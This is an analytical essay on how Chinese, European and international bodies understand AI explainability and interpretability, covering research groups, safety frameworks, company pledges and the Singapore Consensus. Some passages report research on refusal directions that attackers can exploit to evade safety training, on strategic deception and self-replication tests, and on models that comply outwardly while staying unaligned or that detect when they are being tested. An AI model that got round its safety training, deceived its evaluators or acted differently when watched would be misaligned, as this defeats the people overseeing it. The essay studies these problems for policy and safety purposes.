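In 2024 the group applied the method to language models that predict legal judgments. Even when a model reached the right judgment, a significant share of the interactions behind it were faulty. Some linked a defendant to another person's actions, and others gave weight to the defendant's occupation. A court could use findings like these if it had to check whether a stated reason was the real one.

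Calculating interactions requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that gave the same outputs on every masked input would have identical interactions, even if one had memorised its answers and the other worked them out in steps. Quanshi Zhang's group presents interactions as the logic a network has encoded, but a mechanistic interpretability researcher would want to find that logic in the activations and change it there.

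### Inside language models

Researchers at Fudan University, in the same city, do look at activations. In October 2024 He, Shu and colleagues released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained autoencoders at four places in each of the model's 32 layers, in two sizes, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They used the basic version of the model, but the autoencoders also worked reasonably well on the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, so later researchers don't have to train a new set for each version.

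Google DeepMind had released a similar collection for its Gemma 2 models a few months earlier. A researcher familiar with that collection could use the Fudan autoencoders without learning any new concepts. Doubts about whether autoencoders find real features apply to both collections.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation that follows Chinese research and policy closely, lists three papers from early 2025 under "Explainability and mechanistic interpretability" in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In one, a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied models that take both images and text, and found that a few attention heads, the units that make up a model's attention mechanism, reacted to unsafe prompts. Disabling those heads made attacks more successful, which suggests that they help protect the model. The team then trained a simple detector on the heads' activations to flag dangerous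 prompts before the model answered. The detector cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%, and the model remained useful for ordinary prompts.

The detector is a form of linear probe, and disabling the heads is a kind of intervention Western researchers use. Another of the papers, by researchers at the City University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft, looked for directions in activation space that control refusals. According to Concordia AI's summary, one direction dominated, while smaller ones represented related features such as tone and role-play. Attackers could exploit these directions to get around the model's safety training.

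In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for the origin of language models' false answers. They took questions that a model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and trained a classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using only a few of the model's neurons. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to predict many of the errors. Changing the activity of these neurons also changed how readily the model went along with users, for example by accepting a false premise. The same neurons predicted errors in the model before it was trained as an assistant, so the problem probably began earlier in training.

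Chinese regulators also want accurate chatbots, but a provider could meet that demand with better data and more testing, without finding out which neurons caused its model's errors.

### How many papers there are

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found an average of nearly 15 a month in the last six months, up from 6 a month before. The survey sorted the papers into alignment, robustness, wider ("systemic") safety and monitoring, and placed interpretability, defined as "Explaining internal model behavior", under monitoring. Interpretability was a much smaller category than the others.

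The survey included only research on frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. According to the survey, this partly explains the low count, since much interpretability research uses smaller models. The survey's definition would also exclude most of the theory that the natural science foundation funds, and arguably Quanshi Zhang's work on interactions. The survey therefore shows that Chinese researchers had published little on the internals of the largest models by early 2024, but it is a poor measure of Chinese work on 可解释性 as a whole.

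Its two examples of interpretability research are also quite different. Researchers at Peking University read a language model's activations to find out what the model represented about people's beliefs. A group led by Ma Yi at the University of Hong Kong was designing an architecture that people could understand mathematically from the start.

Output has grown a lot since then. Concordia AI's database had over 700 papers by November 2025, according to its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI's July 2026 report counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten. The 2024 survey had found 11 key groups, each with a senior researcher behind at least three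 frontier safety papers.

These totals cover all of AI safety, so interpretability may have grown faster or slower. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a two-week visit that summer, reports that interpretability is rising, but mentions only two papers, both from March 2026. *SafeSeek* is about finding the circuits behind a model's safety behaviour. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* is motivated by the concern that a model can comply outwardly while its internal representations remain unaligned. Amodei and other Western researchers give much the same reason for looking inside models.

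### Transparency in safety frameworks and company pledges

Shanghai AI Laboratory also helps write policy. It published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 and updated it to version 1.5 in 2026. The Framework is voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable models. Developers who follow it identify severe risks, set thresholds, test their models against those thresholds, and restrict or halt any model that crosses them.

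The 2025 text covers transparency in its part on governance, together with public oversight, and uses the term to mean telling outsiders about a model and its safety measures. The laboratory also mostly tests behaviour. Its companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, evaluates models in realistic scenarios for five dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Strategic deception is the danger for which safety researchers most want internal evidence, yet the laboratory relies mainly on behaviour to assess risk, as the EU's Code of Practice does, even though it publishes interpretability research.

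In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). They promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, increase transparency and advance safety research. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes Chinese and Western companies as moving closer together.

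Concordia AI's summary and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, both list transparency and research as separate promises. Concordia AI pairs transparency with external oversight. Studying a model's internals would fit more naturally under research, so a company could keep its transparency promise without doing any such study.

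The follow-up supports the same conclusion. CAICT, the government think tank that runs the Alliance's secretariat, asked the companies to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. In July 2025 it led the release of an expanded version that also covered international cooperation and frontier risks. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reports that CAICT planned to put this version into practice through 披露行动、测试验证 ("disclosure actions, testing and verification").

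The public has received little of this information. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results for only nine models were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Many of the models also came out before the Alliance's commitments, so the figure doesn't measure how well companies have kept them.

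Cognitive Revolution suggests that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job, and may think that publishing their own frameworks would be overstepping. That might explain why Chinese signatories of a 2024 pledge in Seoul never published the risk frameworks they had promised. It explains less well why companies withhold test results, since publishing them wouldn't set a standard for anyone else.

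### Scientists who advise the state

Senior Chinese scientists have complained about black-box models for years but disagree on the remedy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in the Substack newsletter Logogram, compares the views of Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI and Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, divides the field's history into generations. The first relied on hand-written rules and was too rigid. The second learns from data but lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. He wants to build a third that combines knowledge with data, whereas mechanistic interpretability researchers try to understand the AI that already exists. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses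 of current AI.

The natural science foundation's programme closely resembles Zhang Bo's views. It criticises deep learning on nearly the same grounds, proposes combining rules with learning, and has "next-generation" in its name. Many Chinese scientists held such views, so the similarity doesn't prove that he influenced the programme. It does show that scientists' usage reached an official document, which treats 可解释性 as a property that future systems should have.

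In 2021, Huang and six co-authors listed "model uninterpretability" as one source of danger from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks). They suggested that systems that learn how to learn would be easier to interpret. The Logogram essay objects that such a mechanism might be more abstract and so harder to understand, and the paper seems to offer no good answer.

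Zhou's usage is closest to that of Western safety researchers. He and his colleagues proposed a "Causal Ladder" of safety techniques, which places mechanistic interpretability on the middle level, among methods for intervening in a system. The level above includes "counterfactual interpretability", which appears to be a more advanced version of mechanistic interpretability. The Logogram essay describes this as odd, since the term usually refers to older explanation methods, such as telling an applicant that she would have been approved if she had earned £45,000.

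The ladder can be read more charitably, since it borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks questions about what would have happened above questions about interventions. In that sense, a counterfactual could concern what a model would have answered if one of its internal features had been different, which is the kind of question activation patching tries to answer. On either reading, a European lawyer and a Shanghai engineer could easily misunderstand each other over the word "counterfactual".

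Zhou is also the researcher best placed to influence official documents. In 2026 he became chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, as *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports. At its first meeting he called for the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results between countries. But explainability was not among the priorities that TC260 published a few days later, which were security grading for AI applications, assessments of organisations' security capability, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection.

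Other official and semi-official texts do use the word. According to Concordia AI, a committee under MIIT planned a standard on interpretability in March 2025, to be ready within two or three years. A think tank with close ties to China's security authorities has recommended improving interpretability to make AI safer. In March 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, included "improving interpretability and predictability" in his account of AI safety (*The State of AI Safety in China*), and six months later TC260's first governance framework also listed the two together. Scientists have evidently helped make opacity an official concern. But in their documents, apart from the metrology guideline, officials rarely ask anyone to study what happens inside a model.

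### Countries or professions?

A researcher at Fudan and one at Google DeepMind would probably understand each other's work quickly. Both study open models with the same kinds of autoencoder and test claims by changing activations. Neither would learn much from the mechanism descriptions that Chinese companies file with the CAC or the instructions for use that the EU's AI Act requires, because these documents mostly describe what the developers designed.

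Many of these researchers have also moved between the two communities. Zhou spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. When Tsinghua launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as models for it, and the research presented there included credits to Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute (Cognitive Revolution).

That understanding may be mostly one-way. The podcast's host found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua launch, but heard of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to produce daily reports on American safety debates. Researchers who share methods also may not share motives. The host asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The professor said no, and asked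 whether Americans really did.

Interpretability researchers are also divided among themselves. Quanshi Zhang's group and the Fudan team work in the same city and language, and both call their subject 可解释性, but only Zhang's group can do its calculations without examining the network's internals. American researchers similarly disagree over whether saliency maps and probes count as mechanistic interpretability. It is more accurate to say that specialists in a particular method, rather than interpretability researchers in general, understand each other across borders.

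None of this evidence measures understanding directly. A better test would give researchers and regulators in China and Europe the same request, such as "explain why this model refused the loan", and compare their answers. The comparison with regulators may be too harsh, because some researchers also do regulatory work. Zhou chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national internet emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In Europe, Bengio, a computer scientist, helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice chapter that mentions access to activations. Such work requires scientists to understand what regulators need, and puts them in a good position to explain what an analysis of a model's internals can and can't establish.

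## What have states and scientists agreed about explainability in international texts?

Governments agreed in 2019 that people affected by an AI system's output should be able to understand and challenge it. China, the United States and the EU supported that principle, and later international texts mostly repeat its vocabulary and add little detail. Scientists from the same places, writing as individuals, have written more than governments have about models' internals, but in their latest joint text they call the practical value of mechanistic interpretability unclear. Neither the governments nor the scientists have committed anyone to joint interpretability research.

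### What governments have endorsed

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in May 2019. Under its principle on transparency and explainability, those who build and operate AI systems should give people a general understanding of the systems, tell people when they are dealing with one, and let those affected by an outcome understand it. People harmed by an outcome should also get plain information about the factors and logic behind it, so that they can challenge it.

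China isn't an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20 group of large economies, which adopted the principles a month later. The bank could satisfy most of the principle on explainability by telling the loan applicant that a computer scored her and giving her the £45,000 figure, without studying the network's internals.

The G20 supported the principles in the OECD text, including the one on explainability, but only took note of the text's recommendations to governments, which cover investment in research and international cooperation. So China and the United States both supported the part about what companies tell people, but did not promise to study anything together.

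UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, went further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states, including China, adopted in November 2021. The United States had left UNESCO and didn't rejoin until 2023. Under the Recommendation, explainability means making a system's outcomes intelligible, and also understanding the inputs, the outputs and how each algorithmic building block contributes to the result.

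UNESCO's members did not specify what counts as a "building block" of a system. In the bank's system, it could be a whole component, such as the part that checks an applicant's identity, which the bank could describe from its own records. It could also be a layer or an internal feature of the neural network, which only the researcher's kind of explanation could cover. The members also accepted that explainability may conflict with other principles, such as privacy and security.

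In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The Declaration lists transparency and explainability, without defining either, among many issues that need attention, along with fairness, accountability and privacy. For the most capable models, it separately calls for more transparency from developers, as well as safety testing and research. The signatories also warned that these models could be dangerous partly because people don't fully understand what they can do. A safety researcher would see that as a reason to look inside the models, but the signatories didn't draw that conclusion.

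China had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks earlier. The Initiative calls on research and development bodies to improve the explainability and predictability of AI and to keep AI under human control. Chinese companies now encounter some of its wording in domestic texts. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), whose stated purpose is to implement the Initiative, also pairs "explainability and predictability". China's Action Plan for Global AI Governance, from July 2025, again calls for better explainability, along with more spending on research. Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan specifies whether people should be able to understand a decision, a whole system or a model's internals.

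Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and they don't think it lays the groundwork for any particular international agreement. The authorities released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and a week later took a different initiative to the UN General Assembly. The framework may also have been meant for foreign readers, since both versions came with an official English translation. The Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes version 2.0 as helping cooperation under multilateral mechanisms.

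The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The March resolution, led by the United States and co-sponsored by China, encourages states to promote AI systems that people can understand, especially where the systems make or support decisions about them, and it mentions notice, explanation, human review and redress. The July resolution, led by China and co-sponsored by the United States, mainly concerns helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

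None of these texts is legally binding. The table shows who endorsed each one and what its wording on explainability covers.

| Text | Who endorsed it | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principle (2019) | 42 countries, not including China | The decision, with general facts about the system |
| G20 version (2019) | G20 members, including China, the United States and the EU | The same |
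| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | 193 member states, including China | The decision and the system; possibly the model's internals |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | China | Not specified |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States | Not specified |
| UN resolution led by the United States (2024) | The General Assembly, without a vote | Mainly decisions that affect users |
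| UN resolution led by China (2024) | The General Assembly, without a vote | Little; its subject is capacity-building |
| China's Action Plan (2025) | China | Not specified |

Governments have since done more joint work on AI, but apparently not on explainability. According to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, the UN now has a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI. Governments discussed the panel's preliminary findings in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Yao also reports that the summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 moved away from safety towards development, innovation and investment. The report's opening summary covers computing power, languages, standards and access for poorer countries, but doesn't mention explainability.

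Yao's centre presents China's role favourably and blames Western governments for the shift away from safety, so that part of its account warrants some caution. But it also describes development as the main theme of AI policy in most countries, including China. A government that mainly wants affordable models has less reason to devote diplomatic effort to explainability.

### What scientists have written together

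Scientists can agree on more detail than governments can, partly because their agreements aren't binding. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023, bring together senior researchers from China and Western countries. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua helped convene them. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including one on systems that mislead their designers about dangerous capabilities. In Venice that September, they called for international funds to support research on safety and on ways to verify developers' claims. A reliable way to read a model's internals would help with both sets of proposals, but they don't depend on one.

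The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to governments. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the latest edition, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore did not endorse the experts' conclusions, including those about interpretability, by nominating panel members.

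The most detailed joint text on interpretability is the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from two conferences organised by Singapore. The first, in April 2025, had over 100 participants from 11 countries and produced Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The second, in May 2026, had over 100 participants from 13 countries and led to an updated text, Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

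A Chinese standards-setter, an EU official and researchers at AI laboratories have all put their names to one document about how to study AI safety. The 2026 steering committee includes Bengio, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. The other contributors include staff of the EU's AI Office, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT, the Chinese government think tank behind the industry safety commitments.

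These contributors all took part in their individual capacities, and Casper and Mindermann describe the text as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Contributors also do not have to agree with every line. Dan Hendrycks appears in both the 2025 and 2026 lists, though a few weeks after the 2025 conference he published his essay calling mechanistic interpretability a misguided quest.

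A few people also worked on several of these projects. Bengio and colleagues list Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin as contributors, along with Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus. The Consensus describes itself as a companion to the International AI Safety Report and draws on its contents. Any agreement between the two about interpretability is therefore weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than agreement between separate groups would be.

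### From "interpretability" to "understanding"

The 2025 Consensus has a section called "Interpretability" (2.3.3), in the part about verifying that a system meets its specification. Tegmark and colleagues wrote that the purpose of interpretability is to gather evidence that a system is trustworthy by understanding why it behaves as it does. They listed five kinds of work, including mechanistic interpretability, research on whether chains of thought are faithful, and tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples.

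Explainability was one of the five, and it covered only methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific features of its input. A ranking of the entries on a loan form by their effect on the decision would count, but a file on how the bank tested its system would not. Tegmark and colleagues thought such methods could help find errors and decide who was accountable for them, but called the existing tools "often unreliable". The 2025 text distinguished explainability from mechanistic interpretability, which was about how models work and represent concepts internally.

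The 2026 version of section 2.3.3 has a new title, "Understanding system behavior and cognition", and no longer has an entry for explainability. The discussion of chains of thought has moved to the chapter on controlling systems. A short passage on studying models with the methods of psychology replaces them. The explainability entry may have been removed because post-hoc methods have a poor record, but it would have been more helpful to keep the definition and note that record.

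The 2026 text is more guarded about mechanistic interpretability than the 2025 text, which called for methods that could beat black-box baselines. The 2026 text reports that some developers now use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests or to monitor models while they run. But it says it is unclear "if and how much unique, practical value" the techniques offer, and it makes answering that question the main goal of safety-focused work in the field.

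This is a fair summary of the evidence from *AuditBench* and Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders. It sits awkwardly with the section's other statement, that the techniques offer "unique ways" of identifying deception and manipulation. Together, the two statements probably mean that looking inside a model gives access to something no other method can reach, but that nobody has yet shown how much this helps in practice.

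The policy summary at the front of the document reflects the same doubts. It lists the most urgent research in each of seven areas, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but never mentions mechanistic interpretability. Safety researchers would most expect to find it under loss of control, where the priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, chains of thought that people can read and trust, and access for independent evaluators.

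Singapore's officials have described the project in more ambitious terms. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, on the OECD's AI policy site, staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which organised the conferences, called the 2025 text "a common language for international collaboration". They also thought it clarified how to put the OECD principles into practice. In their summary, those principles include transparency and accountability.

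The document doesn't provide such a language for explainability. The glossary in both editions defines "validity", "control" and even "intelligence", but not "transparency", "explainability" or "interpretability". A Chinese and a European reader who disagree about what "explainability" means therefore can't settle the matter by looking it up there. The writers note that researchers use conflicting definitions, and they claim only that the glossary shows how they use the terms themselves.

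### One principle, four sources

The second half of the 2026 volume, a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, also uses the word. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs and making sure people can stop it. The ninth is "Legibility", the capacity to present an agent's decision-making in terms understandable to those who deploy, operate, use or are affected by the agent.

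The companion report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites provisions from three jurisdictions to show that governments already want this. It cites Article 13 of the EU AI Act as a "general mandate for transparency and interpretability" and Article 86 for its right to an explanation. It then gives NIST's definitions of explainability and interpretability. According to the report, TC260's Framework 2.0 "follows a similar logic" by "mandating constant improvement" in explainability and predictability.

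These sources have less in common than the passage suggests.

| Source | What it covers | Who receives the explanation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act Article 13 | A high-risk system's outputs, accuracy and limits | The organisation that uses the system | Binding, but not before December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role in one decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Binding; in practice from December 2027 |
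| NIST framework | Definitions of two words | Depends on the organisation using it | Voluntary |
| TC260 Framework 2.0 | Internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces and outputs | Not stated | Guidance |

Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan scorer, so it isn't general in the sense of covering all AI. The companion report doesn't mention this limit for Article 13, although it mentions the same limit for Article 14 on a later page. "General" could also mean that Article 13 deals with the system as a whole, while Article 86 deals with single decisions. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that every AI agent sold in Europe must be interpretable, when an agent that arranges someone's holiday, for example, would normally fall outside both articles.

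"Mandating" is wrong for the Chinese framework, which Sheehan and Singer describe as "not a binding regulatory document". Only the more modest duties to explain are binding in China. The companion report uses the same verb for the framework's call for emergency stop mechanisms, so this is unlikely to be a single slip. But its chapter on limiting agents' access describes the principle as "not yet an enforceable regulation", so its writers certainly know the difference.

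They may be only an early stage. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 began work on a standard for grading AI risks ten days after releasing the framework, but that standard isn't about explainability.

The claim of a "similar logic" fits NIST and TC260 better than it fits the EU provisions. NIST's two definitions and TC260's list are broad enough to cover a model's internals as well as its outputs, but neither EU article requires an explanation of the internals.

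Other laws could have supported a stronger case. As of December 2026, probably none of the four sources entitles anyone to an explanation, but the GDPR and China's Personal Information Protection Law already do. Unlike the sources in the companion report, both laws concern explaining the same thing, a serious automated decision, to the same recipient, the person affected.

The companion report's purpose partly explains the grouping. One of its three goals is to demonstrate "framework alignment", which its writers hope will make it easier for countries to recognise each other's rules, and people who look for similarities tend to find them. But the writers describe their findings as exploratory and warn that agreement on agents is thinner than in more established areas of AI risk.

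### What the report says about agents

Agents raise a problem that most older explanation methods don't address. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with an agent that reads an application, requests a report from a credit agency, checks the bank's lending policy and then refuses the loan. A ranking of the entries on the application form would explain little, because the refusal may have depended on something the agent looked up. The companion report cites research on the limits of conventional explainability and interpretability methods for systems that act in many steps.

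It describes a proposed "Minimal Explanation Packet", which combines a summary of the agent's plan with a record of what the agent sent to each tool, what the tool returned, and whether the agent complied with policy. With such a packet, a loan officer could see that the agency's reply listed the debts of another customer with the same name, which would help the applicant. Analysing the model's activations would probably not have revealed the mistake, since the model may have processed the wrong report correctly.

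Like any log, the packet wouldn't show how much the agency's reply influenced the decision. The companion report gives diagnosing traces of what an agent did, building standard tools for recording it, and monitoring chains of thought as example practices for legibility, none of which requires access to activations. It acknowledges that chains of thought can be unfaithful, so it doesn't present monitoring as a complete solution.

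Chinese and Western developers both seem to be moving toward making agents' actions easier to follow. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a tool that traces an agent's actions to particular planning steps, tool choices or misread context. Anthropic wants the whole agent to be legible, including its tools and the environment it runs in. In February 2026 China's AI industry alliance issued commitments specifically for agents, in which major developers promise to show users the full chain of steps and flag critical operations as they happen. These efforts are better evidence of a shared aim than the legal comparison, because they involve similar systems and practices. Following what an agent does still falls short of understanding the computation inside its model.

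### Has anyone promised joint research?

Among the intergovernmental texts, the Bletchley Declaration comes closest to a commitment to interpretability research. Its signatories resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of the most capable models. They named no budget, institution or deadline, and interpretability wasn't among the subjects they singled out. The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit, but it reviews existing research and doesn't commission new work.

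The scientists have been more specific about what to study, but they have no power to fund it and are asking others to act. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, one purpose of the 2025 text was to "spur international research collaboration". Casper and Mindermann hope that the new edition will inform research funding, and argue that political leaders and companies have an interest in agreeing to share information and collaborate on research.

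The Consensus also marks some topics as an "area of mutual interest", where competitors could cooperate without giving up much. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. The marked topics include risk thresholds, the management of openly released models, incident reporting, and hardware that could prove a country or company is keeping an agreement. Mechanistic interpretability isn't marked, but the Consensus states that it doesn't mark every example, so the omission doesn't mean its writers thought cooperation on interpretability would be unwise.

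A team from Shanghai and Munich could still use the document in a grant application. It could quote the agreed research question of whether new interpretability methods do anything useful that simpler ones can't, and note that people from Chinese, European and American institutions helped write the document. The team would have to find its own funder, because none of the governments or organisations connected with these texts has committed to funding such work.

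## Is the agreement illusory, and what would make cooperation possible?

Suppose a funder offers money to the team from Shanghai and Munich through a call for joint research on "explainable AI". A data protection lawyer, a Chinese regulator and an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could all support the call but each expect it to produce something different. They would probably agree that a person should be able to learn why a computer refused her a loan. Much of their other agreement would be merely verbal. They would accept the same sentence but read a key word in it differently, and they would disagree if someone spelled out what the word meant.

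### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), studies the opposite problem, in which people seem to disagree but only use a word differently. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. The people arguing agree on where the man and the squirrel are, so separating the two meanings ends the dispute.

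Chalmers detects such disputes by asking the parties to state their disagreement without the suspect word. If they can, the dispute has some substance; otherwise, it was probably only about the word. He also mentions the reverse case, mere verbal agreement, in which people seem to agree on a sentence because they differ over what a key term means.

The ban works on false agreement too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests in an essay on Read the Sequences that people who all talk about "artificial intelligence" should try to describe what they expect to see without that term, or words like "computers" and "think". Their expectations may turn out to conflict. For a commitment between governments or research partners, the test could run like this:

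1. Choose a sentence that every party accepts, such as "AI systems should be explainable". Ban "explainable", its close relatives "interpretable" and "transparent", and the Chinese 可解释性.
2. Have each party write down, without consulting the others, what someone would have to deliver to keep the commitment and what would break it.
3. Let the parties exchange answers. Each then decides whether it would accept the others' versions as keeping the commitment.

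The agreement is real if all the parties accept one another's versions, however differently they phrase them, and merely verbal if they reject them. Many cases will fall in between. Some parties may be unable to write a version at all, which Yudkowsky thinks is common when people have mostly been professing a belief. A government that can't write one hasn't committed itself to anything definite.

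The replacement word can be ambiguous too. A Chinese official might use "mechanism" (机理) to mean how engineers designed the algorithm, while a researcher would take it to mean what the network had learned. Chalmers's method allows the parties to ban the new word as well and repeat the test. He accepts that some concepts may be so basic that people have no other words for them. "Understand" may be nearly that basic, but the parties can still describe what someone who understands should be able to do, such as contest a refusal or predict how a model will answer a new question.

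Chalmers also points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, and the same is true of agreement. Agreement that "we should make language models interpretable" could pass the test between researchers at Fudan and Google DeepMind but fail it between the Fudan researcher and a CAC official.

The G20's principle on explainability does fairly well on this test. Restated without the banned words, it says that someone harmed by an automated decision should get the main factors behind it in plain language, so that she can challenge it. EU and Chinese officials would probably both accept that, since their laws already give people a similar right, though they might disagree about how much detail she should get. The test can't be applied to the Bletchley Declaration, because it only includes explainability in a list.

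### Three readers of one research call

Suppose the call reads, "The programme will develop explainable AI for high-impact uses." The table shows what each of the three supporters might write instead if the funder banned the word "explainable".

| | Data protection lawyer | Chinese regulator | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | One decision about one person | A service and the algorithm behind it | The computation inside a model |
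| Who uses the result | The person affected, and a court if she complains | Officials, with a summary for users | Researchers and people who test models for hidden dangers |
| What they expect to receive | A way to produce short, true reasons that she can contest | A standard form of disclosure and tests that inspectors can repeat | Tools that find internal features and predict what happens when someone changes them |
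| Access needed | Inputs and outputs, with more for the authorities | Company records and technical support | Weights and activations |
| What would count as failure | She can't tell what to contest | Officials can't compare services or trace a fault | The model doesn't change as predicted |

Real people don't always fit these types. An official working on China's metrology guideline, which addresses internal states, or an evaluator at the EU's AI Office might side with the alignment researcher.

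After three years, the programme might deliver software that shows refused applicants what income would have got them the loan. This would satisfy the lawyer, and the regulator might accept it as one part of what users should receive, but the researcher would conclude that nobody had learned anything about the inside of a model. If the programme instead delivered sparse autoencoders for an open language model, with the results of thousands of interventions, the researcher would be pleased, but the lawyer would have nothing to give the applicant.

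Chalmers suggests replacing a contested word with numbered versions of it. Explainability₁ could stand for reasons given to the person affected, explainability₂ for a company's account of its service to the authorities, and explainability₃ for a tested account of a model's internals. The funder then has to decide how much to spend on each, and the three supporters, who all agreed with the original sentence, will disagree about the amounts.

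The three want different things, but they come into conflict only when they share a budget and have to decide whether the programme has delivered. If someone else were paying, none of them would object to the others' work, and all of them could sign a declaration in favour of all three kinds of explainability. The same sentence can therefore be harmless in a declaration and misleading in a contract. Chalmers makes a related point about contracts with a Monty Python sketch in which a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction. Whether he has got what he paid for depends on what "argument" means.

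The exercise also shows that the lawyer, the regulator and the researcher might all want a reliable way to check whether a stated reason is the one the model actually used. The lawyer and the regulator could use it because the CJEU's ruling and TC260's framework both call for accurate explanations. The researcher could use it to test faithfulness.

### What the ambiguity costs

The most direct cost is money spent on the wrong work. The experts who judge the proposals will interpret the call in their own way. If most of them develop post-hoc methods, the programme may pay for better ways to rank the entries on a loan form, which would not help anyone find a hidden objective in a language model. An alignment researcher who had lobbied for the programme might not notice until the funder announced the grants. A panel of mechanistic interpretability researchers could likewise fund work that the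 lawyer can't use.

Companies could also claim compliance too easily. A developer that joined the programme could release a tool for ranking inputs and announce, correctly in one sense, that it had kept its promise to make its AI explainable. A foreign official who took this to mean that the developer understood its models' internals might then ask for less testing. Conversely, a company could publish an analysis of a model's circuits and treat this as a reason not to answer individual customers.

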